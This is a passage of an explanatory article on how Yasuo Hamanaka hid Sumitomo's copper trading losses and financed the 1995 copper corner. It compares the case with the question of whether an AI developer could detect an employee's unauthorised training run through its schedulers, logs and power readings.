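# The Sumitomo copper losses and the detection of unauthorised AI training runs inside a developer

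## Background: Sumitomo, the copper market and AI training runs

Yasuo Hamanaka was the head copper trader of Sumitomo Corporation, a large trading house in Tokyo. For roughly ten years, until 1996, he hid speculative copper trades from the company, which eventually put its losses at US$2.6 billion. Sumitomo had authorised him to trade copper in its name, and he used that authority and the company's credit for trades that, by Sumitomo's account, nobody above him had approved.

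The case bears on a newer question about companies that develop artificial intelligence. These companies own or rent very large numbers of specialised chips, and many of their employees can start computing jobs on them. If an employee or team used the chips to train a large AI model without approval, would the company detect it through its own records, meters and managers?

### Sumitomo's copper business

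Sumitomo and its predecessors had sold copper for hundreds of years. In Hamanaka's time, the Copper Metals Section, known inside the company as the Copper Team, handled this business. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, settled a price-manipulation case against the company in 1998. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, the section mainly supplied copper cathode, the plates of nearly pure metal that refineries produce, to cable makers and rod mills, most of them in Asia.

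A copper merchant earns the difference between the price it pays and the price it charges, and a swing in the copper price can wipe that difference out. Sumitomo therefore also traded on the metal exchanges to hedge, or offset, the price risk of its physical purchases and sales. Its staff called this exchange trading "dealing", and the same section handled both the dealing and the physical trade.

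The CFTC gave no reason for that arrangement, but it makes commercial sense. A hedge has to match a physical deal in tonnage and date, and the person who negotiated the deal knows both. Handing the hedge to another department takes time, during which the price can move. The drawback is that one group then holds all the information needed to tell a hedge from a bet.

Hamanaka joined Sumitomo in 1970, moved to the copper section in 1973 and became head of the Copper Team in August 1987. He had primary responsibility for both the metal and the dealing from then until his reassignment in May 1996. *A copper-bottomed dealer named Mr Five per cent* (Cicutti, 1996) quoted a customer of Sumitomo who said that Japanese trading houses usually moved their staff every two or three years, whereas Hamanaka had spent more than twenty in copper. He also turned down overseas postings. His nickname, Mr Five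 per cent, came from his division's share of world copper trading, which was nearly 5 per cent and made Sumitomo the biggest player in the market. Sumitomo's president, Tomiichi Akiyama, said after the losses came out that he had trusted Hamanaka as "a man of great control, a man of logic".

### The London Metal Exchange and a worked hedge

Most of the relevant trading took place on the London Metal Exchange (LME). Copper buyers and sellers around the world write the LME price into their contracts, so a price change in London affects what a cable maker in Asia pays. In *Manipulation of Metals Futures*, a paper on the Sumitomo case, Gilbert called the LME price the pricing basis for the world copper market, and the LME still describes it as the global benchmark.

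The basic instrument is the forward contract, which the exchange and the CFTC both call a futures contract. It is an agreement to buy or sell copper at a fixed price on a set later date. Under the LME's *Contract specifications*, one contract covers 25 tonnes, and delivery dates run from every day in the next three months to monthly dates more than ten years ahead. Traders exchanged over 170,000 contracts on an average day in 2025, or about 4.25 million tonnes. A week's trading at that rate covers roughly as much copper as the world produced in 2019. Most contracts evidently never lead to delivery, because traders usually close them first by making the opposite trade.

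When a contract does run to its date, the seller gives the buyer a warrant, a document of ownership for a specific 25-tonne lot in an LME warehouse. Warrants were paper in Hamanaka's day, and the LME made nearly all of them electronic only in March 2021.

This example of a proper hedge uses invented prices. A merchant buys 1,000 tonnes of cathode at US$2,500 a tonne, or US$2.5 million. A cable maker has agreed to buy the metal in three months at the LME price on that day. The merchant would lose money if the price fell, so it sells 40 forward contracts of 25 tonnes each for delivery in three months, also at US$2,500 a tonne.

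If the price then falls to US$2,300, the cable maker pays US$2.3 million and the merchant loses US$200,000 on the metal. But the merchant can now buy back at US$2,300 the 40 contracts it sold at US$2,500, for a gain of US$200,000. If the price had risen to US$2,700 instead, the merchant would have gained US$200,000 on the metal and lost the same amount on the contracts. Either way, the gain and loss cancel out, and the merchant keeps its ordinary trading profit.

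A company that needs to buy copper later hedges in the other direction, by buying futures. CME Group's *Hedging with COMEX Copper Futures*, written for users of the New York copper market, gives the example of a manufacturer that expects to need 2.5 million pounds of copper (about 1,130 tonnes) in six months. It buys 100 contracts. When copper rises by 40 cents a pound, the manufacturer pays an extra US$1 million for the metal and gains the same amount on the contracts.

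Without the metal, the same contracts are a bet on the price, and on the exchange they look exactly like the hedge. A broker who sees a merchant sell 40 contracts cannot tell from the order whether they hedge 1,000 tonnes of cathode. Only someone who can compare the contracts with the merchant's physical business can tell.

Margin is the cash or credit that a trader must provide to cover losses on open contracts. The LME says that under its present rules a hedger pays an initial margin and then variation margin, which follows adverse price movements day by day. If copper rose to US$2,700 one month into the example, the merchant would owe US$200,000 in variation margin. Its metal would have gained just as much in value, but the cable maker would not pay for another two months. An honest hedger will therefore often have to find cash for losing contracts, so a request for such cash does not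 prove that anything is wrong. In the 1990s brokers could also accept credit in place of cash, which allowed a client to keep a losing position open for longer.

Copper for later delivery often costs slightly more than copper today, because someone has to store and finance it in the meantime. Traders call this contango. Backwardation is the reverse: copper for immediate delivery costs more, which usually means that metal is scarce. Anyone who has sold contracts without owning copper is then in difficulty, because warrants are expensive when the delivery date arrives and whoever holds them can set the price. The CFTC found that the backwardation rose to more than US$300 in late 1995, when Sumitomo and an American merchant firm held nearly all the copper in LME warehouses.

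Backwardation can also have innocent causes. In the summer of 2026, the LME copper market had its widest backwardation in nearly five years. Shanghai Metals Market's *Short Squeeze → Massive Delivery to LME → Market Normalizes* (2026) attributed it to expected American tariffs, production cuts in Africa, late arrivals of imported metal and the timing of delivery dates. An unusual price is therefore a reason to investigate, but someone still has to find out what caused it.

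### Training runs and how a developer divides its chips

A training run is a computing job that uses data to adjust a model's internal numbers, of which a large language model has billions. The job feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the real text, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this with new batches for weeks on thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange their results. The job periodically saves a copy of the numbers, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can restart it after a fault, and the finished model is a set of files containing the final numbers.

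The first phase of training, called pre-training, is usually the longest and uses a broad collection of data. Shorter phases, called post-training, then adapt the model for particular uses. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it takes up chips for as long as the model has users.

Developers divide their chips among all of these and other work. Before a large run, researchers test ideas in many smaller ones. They also generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Developers keep some chips idle in reserve for hardware faults, a surge of users or the next big job. Other chips sit idle because a job has crashed or its owner is still debugging it.

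Companies rarely disclose what share of their research and development computing budget goes to final training runs, which produce the models they release. The best public estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about US$5 billion on this computing in 2024, of which final runs took an estimated 9.6 per cent. The estimated shares at two smaller Chinese developers were 22.6 per cent of US$141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of US$216 million at Z.ai.

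These are estimates with wide error bars, they cover only three companies, and they measure spending rather than calculations performed. The OpenAI figure is also old for such a fast-growing industry. OpenAI committed to spending about US$50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Still, the three companies differ greatly in size and business, and each spent most of its research money on something other than the runs that outsiders hear about. This matters here because an unapproved run would have to pass for one of a developer's many smaller jobs. Everyone at the developer is likely to know about the flagship run, but far fewer people will know what each smaller job is for.

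Spending on computing is large enough that a small fraction of it matters. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's prospectus that the AI developer Anthropic spent US$5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. A full year of MiniMax's research computing would cost about 2.5 per cent of that amount.

Three units recur in any discussion of such jobs:

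- A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and engineers state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP.
- A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour. A thousand chips reserved for a day make 24,000 chip-hours, which would cost between US$36,000 and US$72,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assumed.
- Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assumed only 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, so a chip can be fully booked and still do far less arithmetic than its maker advertises.

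The scheduler is the software that allocates the chips. A researcher submits a request that names the program to run, the number of chips, the time needed and usually a project to charge. The scheduler checks that the researcher's account has permission and enough quota left, queues the job by priority, starts it when chips become free, and releases them at the end. It also logs who used which chips and when, along with the project name the researcher entered. The log does not show whether the program did what that name suggests, just as a broker's record of 40 contracts does not show whether there was any copper.

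The largest developers no longer run all their work through one scheduler in one building. Anthropic uses several makes of chip from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and rents additional chips from SpaceX. Forlini described a "proprietary orchestration layer" that the company built to decide which work runs on which chips across its cloud providers. Outside companies therefore have some knowledge of the work, and Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its computing needs.

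### The comparison

In both cases an insider with real authority uses the firm's resources for something the firm has not approved. At Sumitomo the authority was the right to trade copper in the company's name, and the resources were its money and credit. At an AI developer the authority would be the right to start large computing jobs, and the resource would be chip-hours. The forbidden activity is hard to detect because it is the same kind of activity as the permitted one. Someone who saw a copper trader buying copper, or an AI researcher training a model, would have no reason to stop them.

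Whether Hamanaka's trading was approved is less clear than the case's reputation suggests. Sumitomo maintained that he acted without the authorisation or knowledge of his superiors. The CFTC expressly made no finding on that claim and held the company responsible regardless, but it did find that the early speculation involved a second Sumitomo employee. A colleague's knowledge, or even a manager's informal agreement, is not the same as the firm's consent. The same applies to computing. An unsanctioned run is a training run that the developer's proper approval process has not approved, or one that departs materially from what was approved. A run is therefore still unsanctioned if a team leader without the power to approve it lets it through, or if a researcher obtains approval for a small experiment and then runs a large one under its name.

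This leaves out related problems, such as outsiders who break into a developer's systems, or a leadership that approves a run and conceals it from a government. The question is hypothetical and does not assume that an unsanctioned run has taken place at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other named developer.

An unauthorised training run may leave a developer much less time to detect it than Sumitomo had to detect Hamanaka's losses. Hamanaka had to keep finding money for his losing copper position year after year, and each new loan or contract gave another bank or broker a chance to become suspicious. A training run leaves no such losses to fund. It occupies chips that colleagues could have used and draws power while it lasts, but it may be over in a few weeks.

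## How the trades were kept out of Sumitomo's books

### The first losses, 1985 to 1987

The Tokyo District Court, which sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison in March 1998, found that he and Saburo Shimizu started trading copper off the books in 1985. At the time, Shimizu led the Copper Team and Hamanaka was its deputy leader. Hamanaka became head about two years later. *Rogue copper trader draws eight-year prison term* (The Japan Times, 1998) reports that the court put the losses at ¥6.5 billion by the time Shimizu left Sumitomo in 1987, or about US$59 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used for the final loss.

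Six years later, the same court reached the same figure in Sumitomo's civil suit against a bank that had lent money to Hamanaka. The judgment, Courts of Japan's *平成１１年(ワ)第１２１４２号損害賠償請求事件* (2004), states that he was deputy leader from April 1981 and leader from August 1987, the month that the CFTC also gives. Treasury Today's *The rise and fall of Mr Copper* states that he led the team from 1986, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Sumitomo Copper Trader Arrested* dated Shimizu's resignation to 1988. August 1987 is better supported, because Sumitomo and the bank accepted the judgment's career dates even though they disagreed about much else in court. Hamanaka therefore took over a team that already had a large concealed loss, which he and at least one other person had known about.

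The CFTC and the civil court describe the origin of that loss a little differently. The CFTC found that the team first lost money on its ordinary purchases and sales of metal, and that Hamanaka and another employee then speculated in futures to make up for it and lost more. The civil court mentioned only the exchange trading, in which the two men bet on futures and options and the price moved against them. The accounts are compatible, since the CFTC's version adds a reason for the bets.

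The details of both may be unreliable, because the civil court's findings on the early years rest largely on Hamanaka's own testimony. The criminal court had complained that he admitted only what the evidence already proved and was "unnatural and vague" about the rest.

Shimizu's part remains the least certain. In September 1996 Sumitomo said it suspected he had helped with the unauthorised trades. A month later it said it had no evidence against anyone but Hamanaka and would not press charges. Business Standard's *10-Yr Jail Term For Hamanaka Urged* (1998) reported that prosecutors nevertheless told the court in 1998 that both men had profited personally from the scheme. The Japan Times' *Hamanaka betrayed Sumitomo, prosecution says* (1998) reported that they put Hamanaka's gains at about ¥330 million. That is a little over 0.1% of the final loss, so theft accounts for very little of it.

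### Why the bets grew

The arithmetic of recovering a loss explains much of the growth. Suppose a trader has hidden a loss of US$10 million and expects copper to rise from US$2,500 to US$2,600 a tonne. He needs contracts to buy 100,000 tonnes to get the money back, because each tonne would gain US$100. If the price falls to US$2,400 instead, he loses another US$10 million and needs contracts for 200,000 tonnes to recover the full US$20 million from the next US$100 rise. He needs still more to cover the interest on whatever he borrowed to pay for the first loss.

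The trader could stop at any point by closing the contracts, but then somebody would have to pay the broker, and a payment of that size would need an explanation. Stopping is therefore harder when the loss is hidden. A trader whose manager knows about a US$10 million loss can accept the criticism and start again.

Hamanaka's losses grew about 44-fold in just under nine years, from ¥6.5 billion in August 1987 to ¥285 billion in June 1996, doubling roughly every nineteen months on average. The growth was surely less steady than that, because the copper price moved both ways and he must have had good years. His lawyers argued that he carried on to recover the firm's money, but the judge thought he did so to protect his fame as a trader.

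### How a loss disappears from a set of accounts

Companies record each transaction in at least two places, so that the entries balance. When a company pays a broker US$10 million to settle a losing trade, its cash falls by US$10 million and its profit for the year falls by the same amount. To hide the loss, a dishonest trader has to replace the fall in profit with another entry. The simplest way is to invent a debt by recording that some customer owes the company US$10 million.

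| | Honest record | False record |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | down US$10 million | down US$10 million |
| Money owed to the company | no change | up US$10 million |
| Profit | down US$10 million | no change |

Both versions balance, so either will pass a check that the entries add up. In the false version, the company seems to have exchanged cash for another asset of equal value, a debt owed by a customer. Only someone who asks the supposed customer about the debt will learn that it does not exist.

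The trader can also make himself look successful. If he records a debt of US$15 million, the same losing trade appears to have made a profit of US$5 million. The civil court found that Hamanaka did something very similar when he entered fictitious receivables (sums owed by customers) to show profits he had not made.

Nobody will ever pay an invented debt, so the trader must eventually replace it with a new false entry or find real cash and pass it off as the customer's payment.

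The trader can avoid this difficulty by leaving the trade out of the accounts, but the broker still wants US$10 million, and the trader cannot take it from the company's cash without making an entry. He might borrow the money in the company's name and leave the loan out as well. The company then owes a lender US$10 million plus interest, and its accounts show neither the loss nor the debt.

A trader who wants to conceal a loss must omit it from the books or mislabel it, and must find cash or credit to pay for it. The civil court found that Hamanaka raised cash through sham sales of copper warrants and by selling options. An option seller receives a fee immediately for promising to buy or sell copper later at a fixed price, but risks a larger loss when that promise comes due. Banks and brokers also supplied credit.

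### The notebooks

The CFTC found that Hamanaka did not enter the unauthorised speculative trades in Sumitomo's normal bookkeeping system. He tracked them in a series of personal notebooks. He would have needed some record, because each contract had its own tonnage, price, delivery date and broker. If he had forgotten a delivery date, the broker would have contacted Sumitomo to ask for instructions.

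The Courts of Japan judgment says that he handled part of the trading off the books, and it lists the fictitious receivables as a separate method. So some losses never reached Sumitomo's accounts, while others were recorded there and cancelled with a false entry.

The notebooks did not affect the brokers' records. Every exchange trade has a broker on the other side who keeps a copy, so an omission in Tokyo went unnoticed only as long as the brokers' paperwork did not reach anyone who would compare it with the ledger. A July 1996 *Maclean's* article, republished in The Canadian Encyclopedia as *Copper Trading Scandal*, said that sales records normally went to Hamanaka instead of the accounting department. The article appeared within weeks of the company's announcement and before any trial, but its account fits the rest of the evidence.

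The hidden trading was probably larger than the recorded trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Copper Markets Brace for an Uncertain Week* relayed a press report of unauthorised trades worth up to US$20 billion a year, twice the amount in the official records. In the civil case, the bank put the trader's recorded and unrecorded trading at about ¥3 trillion a year, close to the press report's combined total. This is weak confirmation, because the bank wanted to portray Sumitomo as careless and may have taken its figure from similar press reports. Both figures measure the value of all the copper bought and sold, which can be many times the money at risk.

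### False reasons for real payments

Hamanaka used Sumitomo's foreign subsidiaries for payments that were too large to leave out of everybody's books. The criminal court convicted him of defrauding the Hong Kong subsidiary of US$770 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Copper Trader Charged With Fraud* (1996), Sumitomo said that he had invented copper deals over two months in late 1994 because he needed cash for the cover-up.

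Sumitomo described the method in its civil suit. Hamanaka would tell the subsidiary in Hong Kong or London that it had bought warrants from a copper dealer and should pay for them. No warrants had changed hands, and the payment settled his losses with the dealer. He would also tell the subsidiary that it had sold warrants to a bank and should expect the proceeds, which were really a loan. To the subsidiary's staff, these looked like a purchase and a sale of copper, both ordinary transactions for a metals business.

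The court found that on 27 July 1995 the bank sent US$205 million to the Hong Kong subsidiary's account. Because of what Hamanaka had told them, the staff there believed it was payment for warrants they had sold. No such sale had taken place, but on 31 August they paid the bank US$1,410,073.45 as an adjustment to it.

Unlike in the notebook trades, the money did arrive in Hong Kong and leave again, so a clerk who checked the subsidiary's ledger against its bank statement could have found that the two matched. The amount and date would have been correct, but the stated reason was false.

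### Forged signatures and false confirmations

The criminal court found that Hamanaka forged his superiors' signatures on four documents between September 1993 and September 1994. Prosecutors said that in one case he signed for a director of the metals department and a more senior executive on a trading contract with a subsidiary of the American investment bank Merrill Lynch. Later in 1994 he forged another executive's signature on further Merrill Lynch contracts. Sumitomo officials said he had faked two supervisors' signatures on documents giving him full authority to trade copper and transfer funds (Dorman, 1996, *Copper-trading king jailed*). Hamanaka pleaded guilty on the first day of his trial, answering "That is correct" to each charge (The Irish Times, *Copper trader guilty*).

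A forged signature deceives both the broker, who takes it as proof that the client's management approved the arrangement, and the managers, who never see the document. Merrill Lynch and another broker, Credit Lyonnais Rouse, both maintained in 1996 that Hamanaka's superiors had authorised his accounts. The forgeries would explain how the brokers could have believed this.

The four documents date from at least eight years after the hidden trading began. He may have forged others earlier. Sumitomo told Dorman that it had chosen forgery for its first complaint because this might be the easiest charge to prove, so the four may be only the forgeries that prosecutors could prove.

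But Hamanaka may also have had little need to forge documents before 1993, because his real authority was very wide. The civil court described a notice that Sumitomo sent to LME member firms around 1 February 1994, in the name of the director who headed its metals division. It authorised him to place orders, confirm that brokers had carried them out, give payment instructions and sign contracts for every kind of copper trade connected with the exchange. A broker who held that notice had no obvious reason to ask Tokyo about an individual order.

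The same court ruled that Hamanaka's off-book trades with copper dealers, though hidden from Sumitomo's managers, were in principle binding on the company because he had authority to trade copper. Sumitomo could escape an obligation only by showing that the particular dealer knew Hamanaka was breaking internal limits, or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

Invented trades, unlike unrecorded ones, had no genuine broker's confirmation. A broker sends the client this document after a trade, stating the quantity, price and date. A trader who entered a fictitious trade in the books therefore had to forge a confirmation or persuade a broker to write one. Asking a broker was risky because it showed an outsider that something was wrong. Allegations that Hamanaka had tried to fake trading records surfaced about 1991, after a broker complained about false trades.

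### The "B" accounts

From 1994, much of the trading no longer came from Hamanaka's desk. He had begun working with a new copper merchant in New York and arranged for its staff to trade in Sumitomo's name.

The CFTC's 1998 order did not name this merchant. It was Global Minerals and Metals Corporation, which started business in 1993, according to the allegations summarised in *In re Copper Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin). The CFTC filed a complaint against Global and two of its staff in 1999. It also accused Merrill Lynch companies of helping the scheme, and two of those companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

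According to the CFTC's settlement, *In the Matter of Global Minerals & Metals Corp*, Hamanaka and his partners needed finance by the spring of 1994 for the very large positions they were planning. A managing director at a Merrill Lynch company in London proposed a new Sumitomo account, backed by Sumitomo's credit line, that the partners could also trade. This became the Sumitomo "B" account. Hamanaka set up similar accounts at several other brokers.

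Hamanaka opened the accounts by giving the merchant, Global, a power of attorney, which let it act for Sumitomo. He forged his superiors' signatures on the paperwork. Global's staff could then buy and sell LME futures for Sumitomo using Sumitomo's credit.

Besides providing credit, the accounts helped hide the trading. Orders for the "B" account came from another company's office in New York, whereas a colleague sitting near Hamanaka might have overheard him placing enormous orders by telephone. Several brokers each held part of the position, so none could see all of it from its own books. Each broker's client on paper was Sumitomo, a famous company with an obvious reason to trade copper. By the end of September 1995, the "B" account at Merrill Lynch alone held some 31,200 contracts, for about 780,000 tonnes of copper.

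### The supply contracts

A position of that size needed a commercial reason, and a series of contracts between Sumitomo and Global provided one. Starting in late 1993, Sumitomo agreed to buy copper from the merchant every month. Six contracts signed by 15 June 1994 covered 834,000 tonnes, at roughly 10,000 tonnes a month in 1994 and 30,000 a month in 1995 and 1996. A seventh, dated 1 December 1994, added 30,000 tonnes a month for 1997, bringing the total to 1,194,000 tonnes.

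Two of the terms were odd. Sumitomo had to pay the higher of the LME price at the time of shipment and a minimum price. In return, Global had to pay Sumitomo 30 per cent of any gain on the futures it bought to hedge the contracts, measured from the minimum price.

In an example with invented prices, a month's shipment of 30,000 tonnes has a minimum price of US$2,000 a tonne, and Global has bought futures at the same price. If copper is at US$2,500 a tonne when the shipment falls due, Sumitomo pays that price for the metal. Global gains US$500 a tonne on its futures, or US$15 million. It passes US$4.5 million of this to Sumitomo and keeps US$10.5 million.

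If copper falls to US$1,800 a tonne, Sumitomo still has to pay US$2,000, which is US$6 million more in total than the metal is worth. Global loses US$6 million on its futures, but Sumitomo's overpayment covers that loss. On these terms Global takes 70 per cent of the gains when the price rises and bears none of the losses when it falls.

Sumitomo had promised to pay more than the market price for copper whenever the market was low, in return for a minority share of the profit when it was high. A buyer who wanted protection from rising prices would have asked for a maximum price instead. Sumitomo's terms make little sense as a way to supply cable makers, and more sense for someone who already has an enormous bet on rising prices and wants a partner with the same interest. The CFTC found that the terms gave both firms a financial stake in higher prices, and that they were discussing how to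 raise prices as early as February 1994.

The contracts also made the bet look like a hedge for future copper purchases, as in the CME Group example. Global could cite its promise to Sumitomo, and Sumitomo the customers who supposedly wanted the metal. The CFTC found that the contracts let them falsely tell Merrill Lynch and others that they needed physical copper and large forward positions to "hedge" it.

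Half of the 1995 and 1996 copper, about 360,000 tonnes, never went to Sumitomo's customers. Sumitomo immediately resold it to Global's own supplier. On paper the metal passed from the supplier to Global, then to Sumitomo, and then back to the supplier, but Sumitomo never took delivery of it.

The tonnages looked plausible at first glance. At the end of September 1995 the contracts still had 27 monthly shipments to run, or 810,000 tonnes, and the "B" account at Merrill Lynch held futures for about 780,000. Anyone who compared only these two figures would have seen a fairly well-matched hedge. But across all their brokers, Sumitomo and its partners held nearly 2 million tonnes of forward contracts, far more than even the original four-year total. Sumitomo's other business would have justified some of the difference, but the CFTC called the forward positions excessive.

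The Global contracts could also have been checked against customer demand. In the civil case, the bank said that the copper team's physical trade was about 500,000 tonnes a year, while the Global contracts called for 360,000 tonnes in 1995 alone. Sumitomo would have had to buy most of its copper from a firm that was about two years old or find many new buyers, and it would have been easy to ask about either.

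In September 1995 the partners, who planned to push up the price of copper by taking delivery of large amounts of it, told brokers another story: they needed the metal for physical customers. They said they would "sift" the warrants for the best grades in the best locations and send that copper to Sumitomo. The CFTC found that they had invented this story to disguise an attempt to control the copper in LME warehouses.

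### Missing records and false purposes

A trade missing from the company's books still appears in someone else's. Sumitomo could have found the trades recorded in the notebooks by getting a complete list of open contracts from every broker, without Hamanaka's involvement, and checking for any missing from its own ledger.

That comparison would not have exposed the supply contracts, because Sumitomo and Global had really signed them and their copies would have matched. To discover what the contracts were for, someone had to ask which cable makers were expecting 30,000 tonnes a month and trace the shipments, half of which went back to the supplier. The Hong Kong payments had to be investigated in the same way, because the bank statement confirmed the amount but not the existence of any warrants.

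The same position could also be hidden from different people in different ways. Merrill Lynch could see the "B" account in full but had heard a false explanation for it. According to Sumitomo, Hamanaka's superiors in Tokyo did not know what he was doing there at all.

An AI developer could face either problem. The chips' power draw could reveal a training run missing from the scheduler's log. If the run was logged under an approved project's name, the power readings would match the log, and finding the run would take someone who knew what that project was supposed to be doing.

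## How banks and brokers financed the position and the 1995 corner

False entries could keep Hamanaka's losses out of the accounts, but he still needed money to pay brokers. Outside brokers and banks supplied much of it because of Sumitomo's reputation.

### Losing contracts on credit

A trader eventually has to pay for every losing forward contract, but how soon depends on the exchange. Spink's *Copper and culpability*, an account of the London market written in the summer of 1996, says that Comex, New York's copper market, required cash every day. The LME explains that traders realise profits and losses on its forward contracts only on the delivery date. Until that date, a broker in Hamanaka's day could demand cash from the client or let a credit line cover the loss.

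Suppose a trader buys 400 contracts, or 10,000 tonnes, at US$2,500 a tonne for delivery in three months. If the price is US$2,300 a week later, he has lost US$200 a tonne, or US$2 million.

| | Daily cash margin | Credit line of US$5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The price falls by US$200 | The company pays US$2 million at once | The broker counts US$2 million against the line, and the company pays nothing |
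| The price recovers before delivery | The company gets its US$2 million back | The loss disappears without any payment |
| The price is still down at delivery | The company has already paid | The company owes US$2 million |

Under daily cash margin, someone in the finance department has to send the money, perhaps for a trade that is not in the company's ledger. The *EMIR Clearing Services Provider Margin Transparency Statement*, a disclosure for clients who trade through a clearing house, says these regular payments are meant to prevent "the build-up of large, unrealized losses". With a credit line, nearly three months can pass before anyone asks for cash, and nobody will ask if the price recovers in that time.

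The sums in Hamanaka's case were much larger. A fall of US$200 a tonne would have cost US$156 million on the 780,000 tonnes in the "B" account at Merrill Lynch, and almost US$400 million on the nearly 2 million tonnes that Sumitomo and its partners held with all their brokers in September 1995. Honest hedgers face demands for cash too, but demands of that size would probably have led Sumitomo's finance staff to ask what copper the contracts were hedging.

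LME clients did not always have to pay their losses even on the delivery date. Spink reported that they could renew a contract at its "historical price". The trader in the example could then replace his expiring contracts with new ones, again at US$2,500, although copper was trading at US$2,300. His US$2 million loss would carry over into the new contracts, and the broker would in effect be lending him that amount for another three months.

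Spink did not say whether Hamanaka used this method. The LME reviewed it in November 1995 and decided to keep it, but only with approval at board level or the equivalent. This rule could have alerted Hamanaka's superiors to a hidden loss if the broker contacted them directly. A signed form from Hamanaka would not have shown the broker that they had approved, since he was forging their signatures.

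Brokers had ordinary commercial reasons to give credit. Fastmarkets' column *The LME should be exempted from new rules on credit* defended the practice, arguing that metal companies had better uses for their cash than leaving it with a broker. It added that brokers with large balance sheets could offer bigger credit lines to win business.

Hamanaka could use many credit lines at once, which was dangerous for Sumitomo. Spink counted 17 firms that dealt directly on the LME's trading floor and noted that Sumitomo could spread its business among them. Most of its orders also went through intermediaries, which made it harder to tell who held which position. If eight brokers each allow a client US$50 million of credit, the client has US$400 million in total, but each broker knows of only its own US$50 million.

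### Loans booked as copper trades

Credit lines postponed payments, but Hamanaka still needed cash for losses that had fallen due. Two American banks, J.P. Morgan and Chase Manhattan, provided a large amount through copper swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on the price of copper. Usually neither side pays at the start of a swap, but in these deals the banks handed over money immediately.

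*Southwire Company v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*, a 2004 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in a suit by copper buyers, cited press reports about the deals. According to those reports, J.P. Morgan's swap came to about US$400 million, and the two banks together provided up to US$900 million in up-front loans.

The actual contracts were more complex, but an example with invented figures shows how a swap can work as a loan. A bank pays a merchant US$100 million today, when copper costs US$2,500 a tonne. In return, the merchant agrees to pay the bank US$3,600 a tonne on 100,000 tonnes in a year's time and to receive the market price on that day, without any copper changing hands.

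If copper still costs US$2,500 after a year, the merchant pays the difference of US$1,100 a tonne, or US$110 million, which repays the loan with 10 per cent interest. If copper has risen to US$2,700, it pays only US$90 million, and if it has fallen to US$2,300, it pays US$130 million. By taking the loan, the merchant therefore also makes another bet on a rising price.

The merchant receives and repays the money under a copper contract, so it can record both payments as copper trading. According to CNNfn's *Morgan cited on Sumitomo* (1997), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, that was the attraction for Hamanaka, and other banks had lent to Sumitomo by a similar method. A manager who checked a list of Sumitomo's bank loans would not have found these deals.

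People in the business found the contracts odd as soon as they heard of them. The court quoted a derivatives specialist at an uninvolved firm who called one "the strangest kind of commodity derivative I've ever seen" in July 1996. He thought the banks should have asked what Hamanaka was trying to do.

The loans were also very expensive, if Sumitomo's later claim against J.P. Morgan is right. According to The Japan Times' *Sumitomo, U.S. firm settle over copper trading lawsuit* (2002), Sumitomo said that Hamanaka had borrowed US$535 million and repaid almost US$1.2 billion, at an effective interest rate of up to 150 per cent. Sumitomo was suing for damages, so it had an incentive to present the cost at its highest. Some of the extra repayment may also have been a loss on the copper price, as in the example, rather than interest. Still, a large trading house could presumably have borrowed far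 more cheaply through its finance department, so a trader who accepts such terms probably cannot let that department know about the loans.

A third bank, Union Bank of Switzerland, lent him more than US$250 million, according to The Japan Times' *UBS, Sumitomo settle '99 copper suit* (2006). Banks could also lend through a sham sale of warrants, like the one that raised US$205 million for Sumitomo's Hong Kong subsidiary in July 1995.

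### How the corner worked

By the end of September 1995, Hamanaka and his partners at Global could not sell all their forward contracts without pushing the price down before they finished, and borrowing could not solve this. They needed to drive the price up first. Their method was a corner, which means acquiring so much of the available copper that anyone who needs some has to get it from the same owner.

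Most sellers of forward contracts expect to buy them back before the delivery date. Some are speculators who own no copper, while others are producers whose copper is still at a mine or on a ship. They can usually buy back easily because the contract holders also want to close their positions.

In September the partners agreed to take delivery on some of their contracts instead. The sellers then had to find warrants, which were scarce. On 24 November there were 8,666 copper warrants in the whole LME warehouse system, covering about 217,000 tonnes. The partners' forward contracts in September had covered roughly nine times that tonnage.

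At the end of September, the partners controlled about half the copper in LME warehouses. Deliveries into the "B" account at Merrill Lynch began in mid-October, and each batch left fewer warrants for the sellers whose contracts fell due next. The partners owned more than 70 per cent of the copper by 6 November. By 24 November, Sumitomo's accounts at Merrill Lynch alone held 8,098 warrants, or 93 per cent of the total. Including their holdings at other brokers, the partners at times controlled all the copper in LME warehouses.

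They then kept most of the warrants off the market. A seller whose contract was due had three bad choices: buy a warrant at a high price, pay to close the contract, or borrow copper for a while. In the US appeals court opinion *Loeb Industries, Incorporated v. Sumitomo Corporation*, Wood (2002) described how such sellers had to buy physical copper at inflated prices.

Lending copper was profitable because of the backwardation. In an example with invented prices, copper costs US$2,900 a tonne today and US$2,600 a tonne for delivery in three months. An owner of 1,000 tonnes sells them today and also buys 1,000 tonnes for delivery in three months. It earns US$300 a tonne, or US$300,000, and gets its copper back. The borrower makes the opposite trades and pays the US$300 a tonne.

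### Merrill Lynch's overnight finance

A buyer can keep a forward contract open on a credit line, but has to pay for all the copper when taking delivery of the warrants. At US$2,800 a tonne, the 8,098 warrants at Merrill Lynch were worth about US$567 million.

Merrill Lynch provided the money through a pair of trades that it repeated each day. The CFTC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions*, its 1999 settlement with two Merrill Lynch companies, explained how they worked:

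1. A contract in the "B" account reached its delivery date, and Merrill Lynch bought it from the account.
2. At the same moment, Merrill Lynch sold the copper back to the account for delivery on the next day.
3. Merrill Lynch paid the clearing house, which settles trades between LME members, and owned the warrants overnight.
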